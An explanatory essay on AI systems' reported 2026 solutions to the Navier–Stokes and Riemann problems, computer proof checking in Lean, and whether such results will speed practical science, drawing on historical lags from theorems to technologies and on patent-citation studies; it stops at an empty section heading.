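# Will AI's solutions to hard mathematical problems bring practical science sooner?

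## What has AI solved in mathematics, and what is said to follow for other sciences?

An open problem in mathematics is a precisely stated question that nobody has answered. Answering one requires a proof, an unbroken chain of logical steps from accepted assumptions to the statement being proved. Some problems stay open for more than a century. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, chose seven of the deepest open problems as its Millennium Prize Problems and offered a million dollars for each. Six were still open in the summer of 2026. By the end of November, AI systems, one of them working closely with a mathematician, had solved two of the six and had settled or advanced several hundred less famous problems.

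Some people now expect new medicines, materials and other practical results to come quickly too. Others, many of them scientists, think a theorem and a medicine have too little in common to justify that expectation. The argument often gets confused because success in mathematics could carry over in two separate ways. Someone may find a use for the theorem, or the AI that proved it may also be good at chemistry.

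### The results of September to November 2026

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases move. Engineers use them to design aircraft, and forecasters use them to predict the weather. *Has AI cracked a $1m maths problem?* (Freiberger, 2026) describes the open question as whether physically meaningful solutions always exist. According to the equations, the speed of a flow that starts out smooth might still grow without limit in a finite time. Mathematicians call this a singularity, or a blow-up.

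On September 8 the AI company OpenAI showed that blow-ups happen. In the proof that accompanies *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a smooth outside force acts on a fluid that starts at rest. A vortex forms and spirals inward, getting thinner, longer and faster while its energy stays finite. No real fluid moves infinitely fast, so the equations stop describing fluids properly at a blow-up.

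In OpenAI's account, the search began on September 1, when the company set an unreleased model to work on all the open Millennium problems. It ran many copies of the model as agents that could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send each other messages. For the Navier–Stokes problem, staff asked some groups of agents to prove that smooth flows stay smooth and others to prove the opposite. Nearly 100 agents first solved an easier, related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. Staff then moved agents over from the other prize problems, gave them that solution and used another AI tool to carry the most useful ideas between groups. About 88 hours after the start, a group of roughly 10,000 agents had the proof. The Navier–Stokes effort took 2.7 million messages, and Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that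 company executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

The controversy in that headline is over credit, and nobody involved disputes the theorem. Two mathematicians, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, had been working on the same easier, related problem. Scientific American reported that Buckmaster alleged OpenAI went after the proof once it had heard about their method. OpenAI denied this, but acknowledged that a rumor had prompted its effort and said it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

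A month later, on October 6, OpenAI released hundreds more results from the same model. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) counts 372, each of which either resolves an open problem or makes substantial progress on one. Most came from a single agent answering a single prompt, as Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a service OpenAI sells to the public, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The model attempted around 4,000 problems, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026), so it succeeded on roughly nine percent. That rate was practical because each attempt took so little computing.

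On November 20, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that this would give mathematicians the best possible control over how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value.

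Alpöge spent months going back and forth with Claude, according to the press reports collected in Torres (2026), *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he steered the search from a simpler setting toward one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. How much each contributed to the proof is still unclear.

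Four days after that, OpenAI published two results closer to everyday computing. One concerns how many arithmetic steps it takes to multiply two very large matrices (tables of numbers). The other is a new algorithm for linear programming, which means finding the best plan, such as the cheapest delivery schedule for a fleet of trucks, under a list of simple constraints.

### How a computer checks a proof

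Mathematicians have traditionally checked proofs by reading them, which can take years and sometimes misses mistakes. A proof assistant is software that checks a proof written in a formal language by confirming that each step follows from earlier ones. Lean is the proof assistant that mathematicians use most.

A simple example is the claim that two odd numbers always add up to an even one. An odd number has the form 2a + 1, where a is a whole number. The sum of 2a + 1 and 2b + 1 is 2(a + b + 1), which is even. In Lean, the user types in the definition of "odd", the claim and these steps. If the last step reads 2(a + b) + 1 by mistake, Lean reports an error and does not accept the proof. de Moura (2025), who launched the Lean project in 2013, likens the work to an interactive game and thinks its main value lies in trust, because people can build on a checked proof without knowing or believing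 its author.

Writing proofs this way used to be slow. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), the mathematician Alex Kontorovich recalls that a project to formalize one classic theorem about primes moved slowly, with software engineers giving it a few hours on weekends. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model translated and checked the Navier–Stokes proof in 17 hours.

The Riemann proof exists mainly as about 17 million lines of Lean code. Within a day, the volunteers who maintain Lean's shared library had certified it. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) sets out four checks for ways a computer-checked proof could still go wrong. The formal statement has to mean what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. The code has to run without errors. It has to prove that statement and not an easier one that resembles it. And the checking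 program must have no bug that lets a false step through, so the volunteers ran several checkers written by different people in different programming languages. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein separately checked all 175,187 files and found no errors (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

Mathematicians knew the proof was right before any of them could follow it. Rubinstein's guide for human readers was 265 pages long by November 22 and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove.

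The checker matters even more for an AI system than for a person, because it lets the system fix mistakes with little extra work. Suppose a model gets each step right 99 times out of 100. A thousand-step argument then has about one chance in 23,000 of being free of errors (0.99 to the power of 1,000). If a checker flags each bad step as soon as it appears, the model can try that step again, and the whole argument takes only about ten extra attempts. The neuroscientist who blogs as Neuroskeptic (2026) makes the same point in *What The AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Means for Science*, writing that an AI using Lean can try all kinds of approaches, build on the small results that pass, and throw the rest away. But in OpenAI's account of the Navier–Stokes work, the agents found their solution first and the Lean version came afterward, so Lean served as a final check.

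Proving a theorem in Lean is one of the purest examples of a verifiable task, meaning one whose answer people can check quickly, cheaply and reliably. Most work in natural science is harder to verify. A biologist with a hunch about a protein may need months to test it, and the result can be misleading.

### Two kinds of transfer

Transfer of results happens when another field, or a product, uses a proved theorem or a new algorithm. For example, a trucking company's software might plan routes with the new linear-programming method. Transfer of ability happens when the AI system that solved a mathematical problem also does useful work in another science. The model behind the Navier–Stokes proof might, without using any fluid mechanics, propose a molecule that turns out to block a protein that drives some disease.

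Whether a mathematical result is useful and what it shows about an AI's abilities are largely separate questions. Mathematicians already assumed that the Riemann hypothesis was true, and Neuroskeptic notes that it has little direct importance for science. The result may never lead to a product, but it is striking evidence of what Claude can do with a strong mathematician guiding it. By contrast, a narrow program that can only search for faster ways to multiply matrices might find one that saves every data center money, but that would be no reason to think the program could design a drug.

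People often confuse the question of whether AI's theorems will be useful outside mathematics with the question of whether AI's reasoning ability will help other sciences. Even if theorems usually take decades to find a use, AI could still help chemists soon. A model could also reason brilliantly and still prove theorems that have no use outside mathematics.

### From an idea to a drug or a material

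With any kind of transfer, a practical result comes after a long series of steps, most of which involve physical things.

To develop a drug, researchers first choose a target, usually a protein involved in a disease. They look for a molecule that acts on it, then make and test variants until one is strong enough, reaches the right tissue and does not poison test animals. Trials in people come next. Phase I trials mainly test safety in a small group. Phase II trials look for the first signs of benefit in patients. Phase III trials test for benefit in large groups, normally against a placebo or the existing treatment. If the drug passes, a regulator reviews the evidence, and the company must make every batch to the same standard.

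A new material doesn't go through a Phase I trial, but its development has similar stages. First, a chemist or a computer program predicts that a compound will be stable and have some useful property. Somebody then has to make it, and working out a recipe can be harder than writing down the formula. Researchers then measure the real sample, build a prototype, such as a battery cell, and run long tests of how it wears. Finally, a manufacturer must learn to produce the material by the ton at a price customers will pay, and customers who build aircraft or power plants will want to do a lot of testing of their own.

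Reasoning helps at many of these points, since it can lead to a better target or a smarter experiment. But the step that limits the speed of the whole process often has to happen in a laboratory, a hospital or a factory.

### What the laboratories say, and what their critics answer

OpenAI's own announcements are more modest than what others say about them. In September, OpenAI said a major goal of its work is to help scientists "advance research and technology that benefits all of humanity". In October, it wrote that it tests its models on mathematics "and other sciences" so that it can build tools for those fields sooner. Neither announcement names a medicine or material that the company expects.

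Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had made a much stronger prediction in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, that AI would compress fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology into five or ten. His argument depends entirely on AI's abilities transferring to biology, not on the use of theorems. He has in mind an AI that does a biologist's whole job, including choosing and directing experiments.

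The results of 2026 lend that view some support. They came from general models that also write software and read scientific papers, and these models improved much faster than specialists expected. If a system can solve a problem that mathematicians could not solve for 167 years, it is reasonable to ask what it would do with a hard problem in chemistry.

In *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, the astrophysicist Adam Frank (2026) disagrees with people who infer from AI's success in mathematics that it will soon "solve physics" and cure cancer. He argues that mathematics, much like chess, exists entirely inside formal rules, so it was always going to suit machines that are good at applying rules. The rest of science deals with planets, living things and societies, which nobody can derive from axioms. Scientists had to encounter these things before they could ask questions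 about them, and they make progress by experiment. Frank accepts that AI can help design experiments, but says it cannot predict what a new one will reveal.

The comparison with chess seems hasty. Computers have applied formal rules since the 1950s, yet the Riemann hypothesis remained unsolved until six weeks after Frank's essay. Choosing the right steps from an astronomical number of legal ones is much harder than checking that a step is legal, and that kind of judgment could plausibly be useful outside mathematics too. Frank's point about experiments is much harder to dispute. However well a system reasons, somebody still has to find out what a compound does to a human liver. But he doesn't say how many experiments a better reasoner would need, and most of the practical disagreement is about that number.

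Neuroskeptic argues that the effect will depend on the science. In physics, getting the mathematics right is a huge part of the work, so progress there may follow quickly. In biology and the social sciences, a lack of proofs almost never holds back research, so AI's skill at mathematics will not "in itself" advance those fields. This argument is persuasive about whether mathematical results will transfer to other sciences. It is weaker against Amodei, whose hope for biology never depended on proofs. The difficulty of checking results does count against him, though, because biologists have no equivalent of the proof checker Lean and can never be fully confident in their data.

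The third objection came from mathematicians. On September 11, twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, put out a declaration that Terence Tao (2026) posted on his blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Within a week it had more than 7,000 signatures. The medalists wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal, which is understanding. In the past, whoever solved a famous problem had almost certainly found new methods, and other mathematicians then spent years simplifying those methods until they fitted into a textbook. A few of the ideas spread further and became tools that everybody uses, "decades or centuries after". The medalists fear that companies that quickly produce true-or-false verdicts will skip this process, and that the machines' ideas will never be fully developed without mathematicians to work on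 them. They also grant that AI could speed up real understanding, depending on what the people in charge of it decide.

The letter is mostly about the health of the profession, but it also bears on practical uses. If theorems normally reach engineers through people who have understood them, then a proof that nobody has understood won't reach them, and several hundred such proofs at once will create a backlog.

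Not every mathematician accepts the diagnosis. Timothy Gowers, himself a Fields medalist, published his reasons for not signing. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that the standard of understanding has always shifted. The human-made proof of the classification of finite simple groups already runs to thousands of pages that no single person can fully understand. Nguyen says it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret what an AI produces, which he does not necessarily consider a flaw. OpenAI has promised to pay for workshops and conferences where mathematicians can work out what the major AI proofs mean.

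## How has pure mathematics found its uses, and how long did it take?

The Fields medalists said that a few mathematical ideas become everyday tools after decades or centuries, which anyone can check against the historical record. People pursue pure mathematics for its own sake, but some of it is now used in phones, hospital scanners and satellites. The time between a result and its first practical use has ranged from about ten years to more than two hundred.

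### Riemann's geometry and Einstein's gravity

In 1854, five years before he proposed his hypothesis about the primes, Bernhard Riemann gave a lecture on the foundations of geometry. He introduced manifolds, which are spaces where calculus still works even though they can be curved and have any number of dimensions. The surface of the Earth is a manifold with two dimensions. A town map can treat it as flat, but a pilot who flies straight ahead for long enough comes back to where she started. Riemann worked out how to measure the curvature of such a space using only distances within it.

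*The unplanned impact of mathematics* (Rowlett, 2011) collects seven short histories of this kind from members of the British Society for the History of Mathematics. Graham Hoare wrote the one on Riemann. From 1892 Gregorio Ricci-Curbastro, and later his student Tullio Levi-Civita, developed tensor calculus, a way of calculating with curved spaces. In 1907 Einstein had his key physical idea, that a person in a closed box cannot tell gravity from acceleration. He came to see gravity as a curvature of space and time, but he lacked the mathematics to calculate how much a given amount of matter curves them. In 1912 he got help from his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician who knew tensor calculus, and in 1915 he published the general theory of relativity.

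It took 61 years to get from a theory of geometry to a theory of physics, and the physics still had no practical use. It became useful with the satellite navigation system GPS, whose first satellite went up in 1978. Clocks on the satellites gain about 38 millionths of a second a day on clocks on the ground, mostly because gravity is weaker at that height. Without a correction, positions would drift by roughly ten kilometers a day. Engineers needed rockets and atomic clocks before the theory could be useful to drivers.

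Riemann himself foresaw that manifolds might describe the physical world, so their use in physics was a little less accidental than people often suggest. Einstein took from him a set of definitions and, through Ricci-Curbastro, a method of calculating, but he did not need the answer to any famous question.

### Number theory and encryption

Number theory, the study of whole numbers, used to be the standard example of beautiful but useless mathematics. In 1940, the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote that nobody had yet found a military use for number theory or relativity, and he thought it very unlikely that anyone would for many years.

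In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman used number theory to build RSA, an encryption method that lets strangers send someone secret messages without first agreeing on a key. In a toy version, the recipient picks two prime numbers, say 3 and 11, multiplies them to get 33, and publishes 33 along with an exponent, 3. To send the message "4", a stranger cubes it to get 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The recipient raises 31 to a secret exponent, 7, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4, the original message. A theorem that Leonhard Euler published in 1763 guarantees that the second exponent undoes the first. Anyone who knows the primes 3 and 11 can easily work out the secret exponent. Real keys use primes hundreds of digits long, and nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover them from their product.

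So 214 years passed between Euler's theorem and this use of it. For nearly all of that time nobody could have used it this way, because arithmetic on such long numbers requires a computer, and strangers had no reason to exchange secrets until networks connected them. The use also depended on the idea of making an encryption key public, which Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published only in 1976. Once people had that idea, they quickly found a way to carry it out. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at Britain's signals intelligence agency, had found essentially the same method in 1973, reportedly in a single evening, but the agency kept it secret until 1997.

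### Two medical scanners

An ordinary X-ray shows the body as a flat image, so a rib can hide a tumor. A CT scanner takes X-ray readings from many directions, and a computer uses them to calculate how dense the tissue is at each point.

Suppose a slice of the head is divided into four squares, two above and two below, and each ray measures only the total density of the squares it crosses. The rays through the top and bottom rows both measure 6, the rays down the left and right columns measure 7 and 5, and the ray along the diagonal from the top left measures 9. The three rays through the top-left square add up to 22, a total that includes that square three times and each of the others once. The two rows, which include every square once, add up to 12, so the extra 10 must be twice the top-left square, whose density is 5. Subtraction then gives 1 for the top right, 2 for the bottom left and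 4 for the bottom right.

In 1917 the Austrian mathematician Johann Radon proved that if you know the total along every straight line through a flat picture, you can recover the whole picture, and he gave a formula for doing it. The first CT scan of a patient took place in 1971, 54 years later.

Radon's theorem did very little to bring about the CT scanner, though mathematicians like to cite the scanner as a case of a theorem finding its use. The physicist Allan Cormack, who published the idea of the scanner in 1963 and 1964, worked out the mathematics himself and learned of Radon's paper only years later. Godfrey Hounsfield, the engineer at the British company EMI who built the first machine, used a step-by-step method of his own. The two shared the 1979 Nobel Prize in medicine. The scanner would probably have arrived at about the same time without Radon's paper, because it depended most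 on a computer that could handle thousands of readings.

MRI scanners, which use magnets and radio waves, collect measurements one after another, so a detailed picture takes minutes, and the patient has to lie still and often hold their breath. In 2004 Emmanuel Candès, Justin Romberg and Terence Tao, and separately David Donoho, began to show that far fewer measurements are often enough. Their theory is called compressed sensing.

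A coin puzzle illustrates the idea. Suppose one of seven coins has the wrong weight, and you have a scale that shows exact totals. Weighing each coin separately could take seven weighings, but three are enough. You number the coins in binary, from 001 to 111, and weigh together all the coins whose first digit is 1, then those whose second digit is 1, then those whose third digit is 1. If the first and third totals are off and the second is right, the bad coin is 101, number five. This works because only one coin is unusual. Most medical images are similar in that a few numbers describe them well, which is also why saving a photograph as a JPEG shrinks it so much. The computer picks, roughly speaking, the simplest image that fits the measurements.

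By 2007 Michael Lustig, working with Donoho and John Pauly, had demonstrated the method on MRI scans, and in 2017 American regulators cleared the first commercial products. Thirteen years is very quick for mathematics and for medicine. It helped that thousands of hospitals already owned MRI scanners, so manufacturers mainly had to change which measurements the machines took and how software processed them. Geophysicists had also used similar tricks since the 1970s without a general proof that they worked. The theory was hardly pure anyway, because Candès and his colleagues started from a problem in reconstructing medical images.

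### Codes for noisy channels

Every phone call passes through noise that flips some of its ones and zeros. The obvious way to correct these errors is to send each bit several times. If noise flips one bit in a hundred and the sender transmits every bit three times, taking the majority at the other end leaves only about 3 bits in 10,000 wrong. But the data then arrive at a third of the speed, and each further repetition slows them more.

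In 1948 Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, proved that every noisy channel has a capacity, a rate below which the right code can make errors as rare as anyone likes. For a channel that flips one bit in a hundred, the capacity is about 92 percent of full speed. Shannon's proof showed that good codes exist but didn't supply one that a machine could decode in reasonable time, and finding such codes took engineers most of the next half century.

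*Ramanujan in Computing Technology* (2021) gives finite fields as a classic example of pure mathematics with an impact on engineering. A finite field is a number system with finitely many numbers in which you can add, subtract, multiply and divide. On a clock with seven hours, for example, 3 times 5 is 15, which comes round to 1, so multiplying by 5 is the same as dividing by 3. Évariste Galois described these systems in 1830 while working on equations. In 1960 Irving Reed and Gustave Solomon used them to build codes, which later allowed compact discs to play despite scratches.

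Modem design also borrowed from the study of how to pack spheres, as Edmund Harriss recounts in Rowlett's collection. In the 1960s the engineer Gordon Lang was designing modems, which send data over phone lines, and was "harvesting all the mathematics he could find". He described each signal by a list of numbers, which made it a point in space, and put a small sphere around it to allow for noise. If two spheres overlap, the receiver may confuse the signals, so the most efficient modem packs its spheres most tightly. In the 1970s Lang built a modem with eight-dimensional signals, using an exceptionally dense arrangement known as E8. Donald Coxeter, the geometer who had explained the mathematics to him, said he was appalled to see it used this way.

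Some codes were delayed by hardware instead. Robert Gallager published a very good family of codes in 1962, but decoding them was too much work for the computers of the day, and most engineers forgot about them for thirty years. They came into use in satellite television in 2005 and now carry the data in 5G phone networks. Erdal Arıkan published his polar codes in 2009, and they were in 5G phones by 2019.

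### When the need came first

Shannon worked for a telephone company, and plenty of other important mathematics began with a practical problem. In 1654 a gambler, the Chevalier de Méré, asked Blaise Pascal why he made money betting on at least one six in four rolls of a die (a 51.8 percent chance) but lost money betting on at least one double six in 24 rolls of two dice (49.1 percent). Pascal wrote to Pierre de Fermat, and their letters laid the foundations of probability theory. Insurers limited their sales for fear of ruin until Jakob Bernoulli's law of large numbers, published in 1713, showed that selling more policies makes their total losses easier to predict.

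Early in the nineteenth century, Joseph Fourier studied how heat flows. He broke complicated curves into sums of simple waves, a method that engineers now use widely, but mathematicians of his time could not say when such sums make sense. As Chris Linton recounts in Rowlett's collection, mathematicians spent the rest of the century working on this problem, and produced a clear definition of a function, rigorous theories of integration and the beginnings of set theory. In the first decade of the twentieth century this work led to Hilbert spaces, which can have infinitely many dimensions. In the 1920s, about a hundred years after Fourier's work, physicists found that these spaces were what quantum mechanics needed, though nobody had developed them for that purpose.

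The dates side by side show a pattern.

| Mathematics | Practical use | Lag in years | What else had to exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euler's theorem, 1763 | RSA encryption, 1977 | 214 | Computers, networks, the idea of a public key |
| Finite fields, 1830 | Reed–Solomon codes, 1960 | 130 | Digital communication, Shannon's theory |
| Riemann's manifolds, 1854 | GPS, 1978 | 124 | Relativity, rockets, atomic clocks |
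| Radon's formula, 1917 | CT scanner, 1971 | 54 | Computers, X-ray detectors |
| Gallager's codes, 1962 | Satellite television, 2005 | 43 | Fast, cheap chips |
| Compressed sensing, 2004 | MRI products, 2017 | 13 | MRI scanners |
| Polar codes, 2009 | 5G phones, 2019 | 10 | Mobile networks |

In the two cases with the shortest lags, people developed the mathematics with a known engineering problem in mind, for equipment already in use. Where the lag was longer, the mathematics was ready but something else was missing, usually a machine. Having the theorem sooner would have made no difference to RSA, and probably none to the CT scanner. Proving theorems faster therefore helps most where engineers are already stuck on a mathematical question.

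### Do applications need the final answer?

Most of the famous open problems are yes-or-no questions, but engineers usually borrow concepts or ways of calculating from mathematics. For example, Lang used the E8 packing in a modem in the 1970s, and Maryna Viazovska proved only in 2016 that no packing of spheres in eight dimensions is denser. The proof was a great event in mathematics, but the modem had worked for four decades without it, because an engineer needs a very good packing and doesn't need to know that it is the best.

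The security of RSA encryption depends on factoring being hard, which nobody has proved. Banks and browsers adopted RSA on the assumption that factoring is hard. To make RSA keys, a computer must also find large primes. In 1976 Gary Miller devised a fast test for primes that was always correct if a more general form of the Riemann hypothesis was true. Michael Rabin soon changed it to use random choices, so that it no longer needed the hypothesis. After forty rounds, Rabin's test has less than one chance in a trillion trillion of passing a number that isn't prime, which programmers found acceptable.

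*The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), an essay against automated proving, argues that a proof is useful because other people can apply its techniques to different problems, and that confirming the result is correct adds little. The essay also points out that interesting results that start with "if this conjecture is true" keep their value even if the conjecture turns out to be false.

Fermat's Last Theorem is one of the most famous solved problems in mathematics, and no product is known to depend on it. Fermat claimed around 1637 that the equation xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2, and Andrew Wiles proved it in 1994. The proof uses elliptic curves, a type of equation that also protects much of the world's internet traffic, but Neal Koblitz and Victor Miller had already proposed using those curves for encryption in 1985. Earlier failed attempts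 to prove the theorem may have been more useful than the proof. In the 1840s Ernst Kummer, working partly on Fermat's problem, developed new kinds of numbers to repair an argument that broke down. The algebra that grew out of them now underlies some of the encryption meant to withstand quantum computers.

The four-color theorem states that any flat map can be colored with four colors so that no two neighboring countries match. Francis Guthrie asked whether this was true in 1852, and Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976, using a computer to check well over a thousand cases. Mapmakers had never had trouble coloring their maps. Coloring problems do come up in practice, such as when scheduling exams so that no student has two at once. But a diagram of which exams clash usually can't be drawn flat without crossing lines, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Alfred Kempe published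 a proof of the theorem in 1879 that turned out to be wrong, but Appel and Haken later built on its central technique. *The Industrialization of Noise* mentions wrong proofs as another example of arguments that can benefit mathematics even though they give no good reason to believe their conclusions.

Shannon's theorem is an exception. It stated what is possible, and engineers used it directly as a target, to judge how much better their codes could get and when to stop trying. MRI engineers likewise learned from the theorems of compressed sensing roughly how many measurements they could skip. But these results gave numbers, and they concerned questions that engineers were already asking. A yes-or-no answer that everyone had already guessed is much harder to use.

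I think the essay goes too far in concluding that automated proving "freezes mathematics in its tracks". Nothing in the history shows that a technique has to come from a human, and mathematicians can take one from a machine's proof if they understand it. But the history suggests that the value of an AI's proof outside mathematics depends mostly on the techniques it contains. When an AI produces a new algorithm, mathematicians don't have to extract a method from it, because the algorithm is already one.

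### The mathematics that nobody lists

People remember all of these cases because they worked out, so using them to judge pure mathematics as a whole would be survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a group only by its successes. Rowlett gathered his seven histories by asking colleagues for stories of unplanned impact, which left out theories that never found a use. A list of successes can make it sound plausible that "all math is eventually applied math", a slogan that *Is math useful?* (2021) quotes from a web comic.

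We can learn little from Rowlett's seven stories about how often pure mathematics finds a use, because they cover so few of the theorems that exist. *Semantic Search over 9 Million Mathematical Theorems* (2026) describes a tool for searching theorems in research papers. Even if each of the seven stories drew on a thousand separate theorems, together they would account for less than 0.1% of those nine million. That percentage isn't an estimate of how much mathematics is useful, since many of the theorems are small steps in longer arguments and many uses are never listed.

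The bias also runs the other way, because a theory that looks useless may find a use later. William Rowan Hamilton invented quaternions, a number system with four dimensions, in 1843. Physicists preferred vectors, and by 1900 quaternions looked like a failure. About 150 years after Hamilton invented them, they had become standard in robotics and video games because they handle rotations in three dimensions well. Topology, the study of shapes without regard to distance, goes back to Euler in 1735 and had few applications until the 1990s, when biologists began to use it to study knotted DNA. In 1900, a skeptic would have called both of these fields useless, along with most of number theory.

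Some mathematicians conclude that nobody should try to steer the subject. *The Wandering Must Continue* (2026) argues that the apparent uselessness of mathematics makes it strong, and that funding only "useful" problems would produce shallower work. The first claim has some support, since no committee in 1763 could have foreseen that Euler's theorem would help secure online shopping. The second is harder to believe, because Fourier and Shannon both worked on practical problems and the mathematics they produced was not shallow.

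### Wigner's puzzle

Survivorship also matters to a famous argument that mathematics fits the world surprisingly well. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Mathematics in the Natural Sciences*, Wigner (1960) observed that mathematicians choose their concepts largely for beauty and for the clever arguments they allow. Physicists then use some of these concepts to describe a limited set of observations, and the resulting laws prove accurate far beyond those observations. Newton could check his law of gravity to within about 4 percent, and it later proved accurate to less than a ten-thousandth of a percent. Physicists first tested the equations of quantum mechanics on simple cases such as hydrogen, and the equations later gave the energy of helium to about one part in ten million. Wigner, who won a Nobel Prize in physics, saw no rational explanation for this and called it a miracle. He described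 mathematics as "in a very real sense, the correct language" (quoted in Hester, 2019).

Selection partly explains why mathematics suits physics so well. Physicists try many mathematical descriptions and keep the ones that work, and they choose to study phenomena that mathematics can handle. Shared history explains more of it, because calculus developed alongside mechanics and Fourier's waves came from the study of heat. Neither explanation fully accounts for how accurate the mathematics is, because choosing descriptions that fit existing data doesn't explain why the fit can improve a thousandfold on data collected later.

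Another reply to Wigner accepts that mathematics is surprisingly effective in physics but doubts that this extends to biology. The mathematician Israel Gelfand is said to have remarked that the only thing more unreasonable than the effectiveness of mathematics in physics is its ineffectiveness in biology. Wigner's own examples all come from physics, where a few exact laws cover an enormous range of cases. A cell has thousands of interacting parts that did not evolve to be simple, and no short equation predicts what a new drug will do to it. So even someone who finds Wigner convincing has little reason to expect a burst of new theorems to produce many new medicines.

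### Counting links between papers and patents

One way to avoid the selection problem is to count everything. Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones did this in *The Dual Frontier*, a 2017 paper in *Science* that linked 4.8 million US patents to 32 million research papers. Patents have to list the earlier work they build on, including research papers, and papers cite other papers. Kellogg Insight's *The Surprisingly Short Journey from Ivory Tower to Patent Office* (2017) explains how the pair turned these references into a measure of distance.

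Suppose a patent for a modem cites an engineering paper on codes, which cites a paper on sphere packing, which cites a paper on pure algebra. The engineering paper has a citation distance of 1, the packing paper 2 and the algebra paper 3. Only the shortest route counts, so if a second patent cites the packing paper directly, the packing paper's distance drops to 1 and the algebra paper's to 2.

Of the papers that had been cited at least once, 80 percent connected to a later patent through a chain of citations, typically two to four links long, and 61 percent of patents led back to a research paper. Patents in nanotechnology, biomaterials and computer science were the most likely to cite research. Patents were less likely to cite mathematics papers directly than papers from any other field, but mathematics still had substantial indirect links to them. That fits the cases above, in which an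 idea usually reached a product through physicists or engineers who had already adapted it for their own work.

The 80 percent figure is less impressive than it sounds. It leaves out papers that nobody ever cited, and a long chain of citations can connect almost anything. An author may cite a paper only to say that other people have worked on the topic, and three such citations in a row would still count as a link.

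The lags in the study are short. On average, a patent came about six years after the papers it cited directly, and indirect links usually took less than 20 years. Jones told Kellogg Insight that discoveries bring benefits "in a couple of decades, not 50 or 100 years in the future". But the papers date from 1945 to 2013 and the patents from 1976 to 2015, so the data could not contain a lag of more than 70 years, and they exclude Euler, Galois, Riemann and Radon. The figures describe how quickly modern research leads to a patent when it does, and can't rule out much longer waits.

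Other studies have found quite different lags, depending on the field and on what they counted:

- Science|Business' *Basic research takes an average of 3.7 years to be cited* (2023) reports on 6,671 projects that the European Research Council funded between 2007 and 2016. Patent applications had cited work from 40 percent of them. The average is low partly because slower uses had not had time to appear.
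- Patents that drew on research into how people use computers cited papers that were 10.5 years old on average, according to *Breaking Out of the Ivory Tower* (2023). References that the inventors supplied were almost twice as old as those that patent examiners added, at 11.8 years against 6.
- *Sleeping Beauties Cited in Patents* (2016) looked at 389 physics papers that went largely unnoticed for years before other scientists took them up. Patents eventually cited 62 of them, after 13.7 years on average and 29 at the longest.

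Only one of the later studies treats mathematics separately. *Linking Science and Industry* (Dorta-González, Rodríguez-Caro and Dorta-González, 2025) compares patent citations to papers published in six fields between 2014 and 2023. Mathematics again came last, behind genetics, pharmacology, engineering, biochemistry and physics. The average paper in the sample had 1.89 patent citations, and a mathematics paper had about 1.1 fewer than a genetics paper that was similar in age, funding and other respects. The sample contains only papers that at least one patent had cited, so it can't show how likely a mathematics paper is to be cited by a patent at all, which is probably where mathematics falls furthest behind. The study also covers only ten years, so it would miss all but the quickest cases in the table above.

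### What patents miss

Patents are a poor record of where mathematics is used. The United States and Europe don't allow patents on theorems or mathematical methods as such, and much mathematics reaches the public through unpatented software. For example, a programmer who uses quaternions to rotate a game character calls a library function without citing any source.

Textbook knowledge disappears from citations in the same way. An engineer who breaks a signal into waves doesn't cite Fourier, because everyone in the field learned the method as a student. The more thoroughly people absorb a mathematical idea, the less often they mention its source, so citations undercount the most successful ideas.

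Inventors also fail to cite some of the science they use. In surveys of inventors who said their patents relied on research, between 30 and 65 percent of the patents cited no scientific paper. Citations can also overstate the use of science, because examiners add references that the inventor may never have read. Dorta-González and colleagues cite an earlier finding that only 24 percent of the academic papers listed on the front page of a patent also appear in its main text.

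These gaps probably make patent citations understate the usefulness of mathematics more than that of biology, where a company that patents a molecule cites the papers behind it. Biology and the health sciences accounted for half of the roughly 642,000 citations to research articles in US patents in 2024, according to the National Science Board's *Science & Engineering Indicators* (2026). Mathematics is surely more useful than its place at the bottom of the patent citation rankings suggests, but nobody has measured by how much.

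## What practical difference do the newly solved problems make?

Engineers had found ways to work around all of these problems long before AI solved them. They designed aircraft without knowing whether solutions to the equations of fluid flow always stay smooth, and they built encryption on large primes without a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A solution therefore helps in practice only if it improves on existing methods.

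### A fluid that reaches infinite speed

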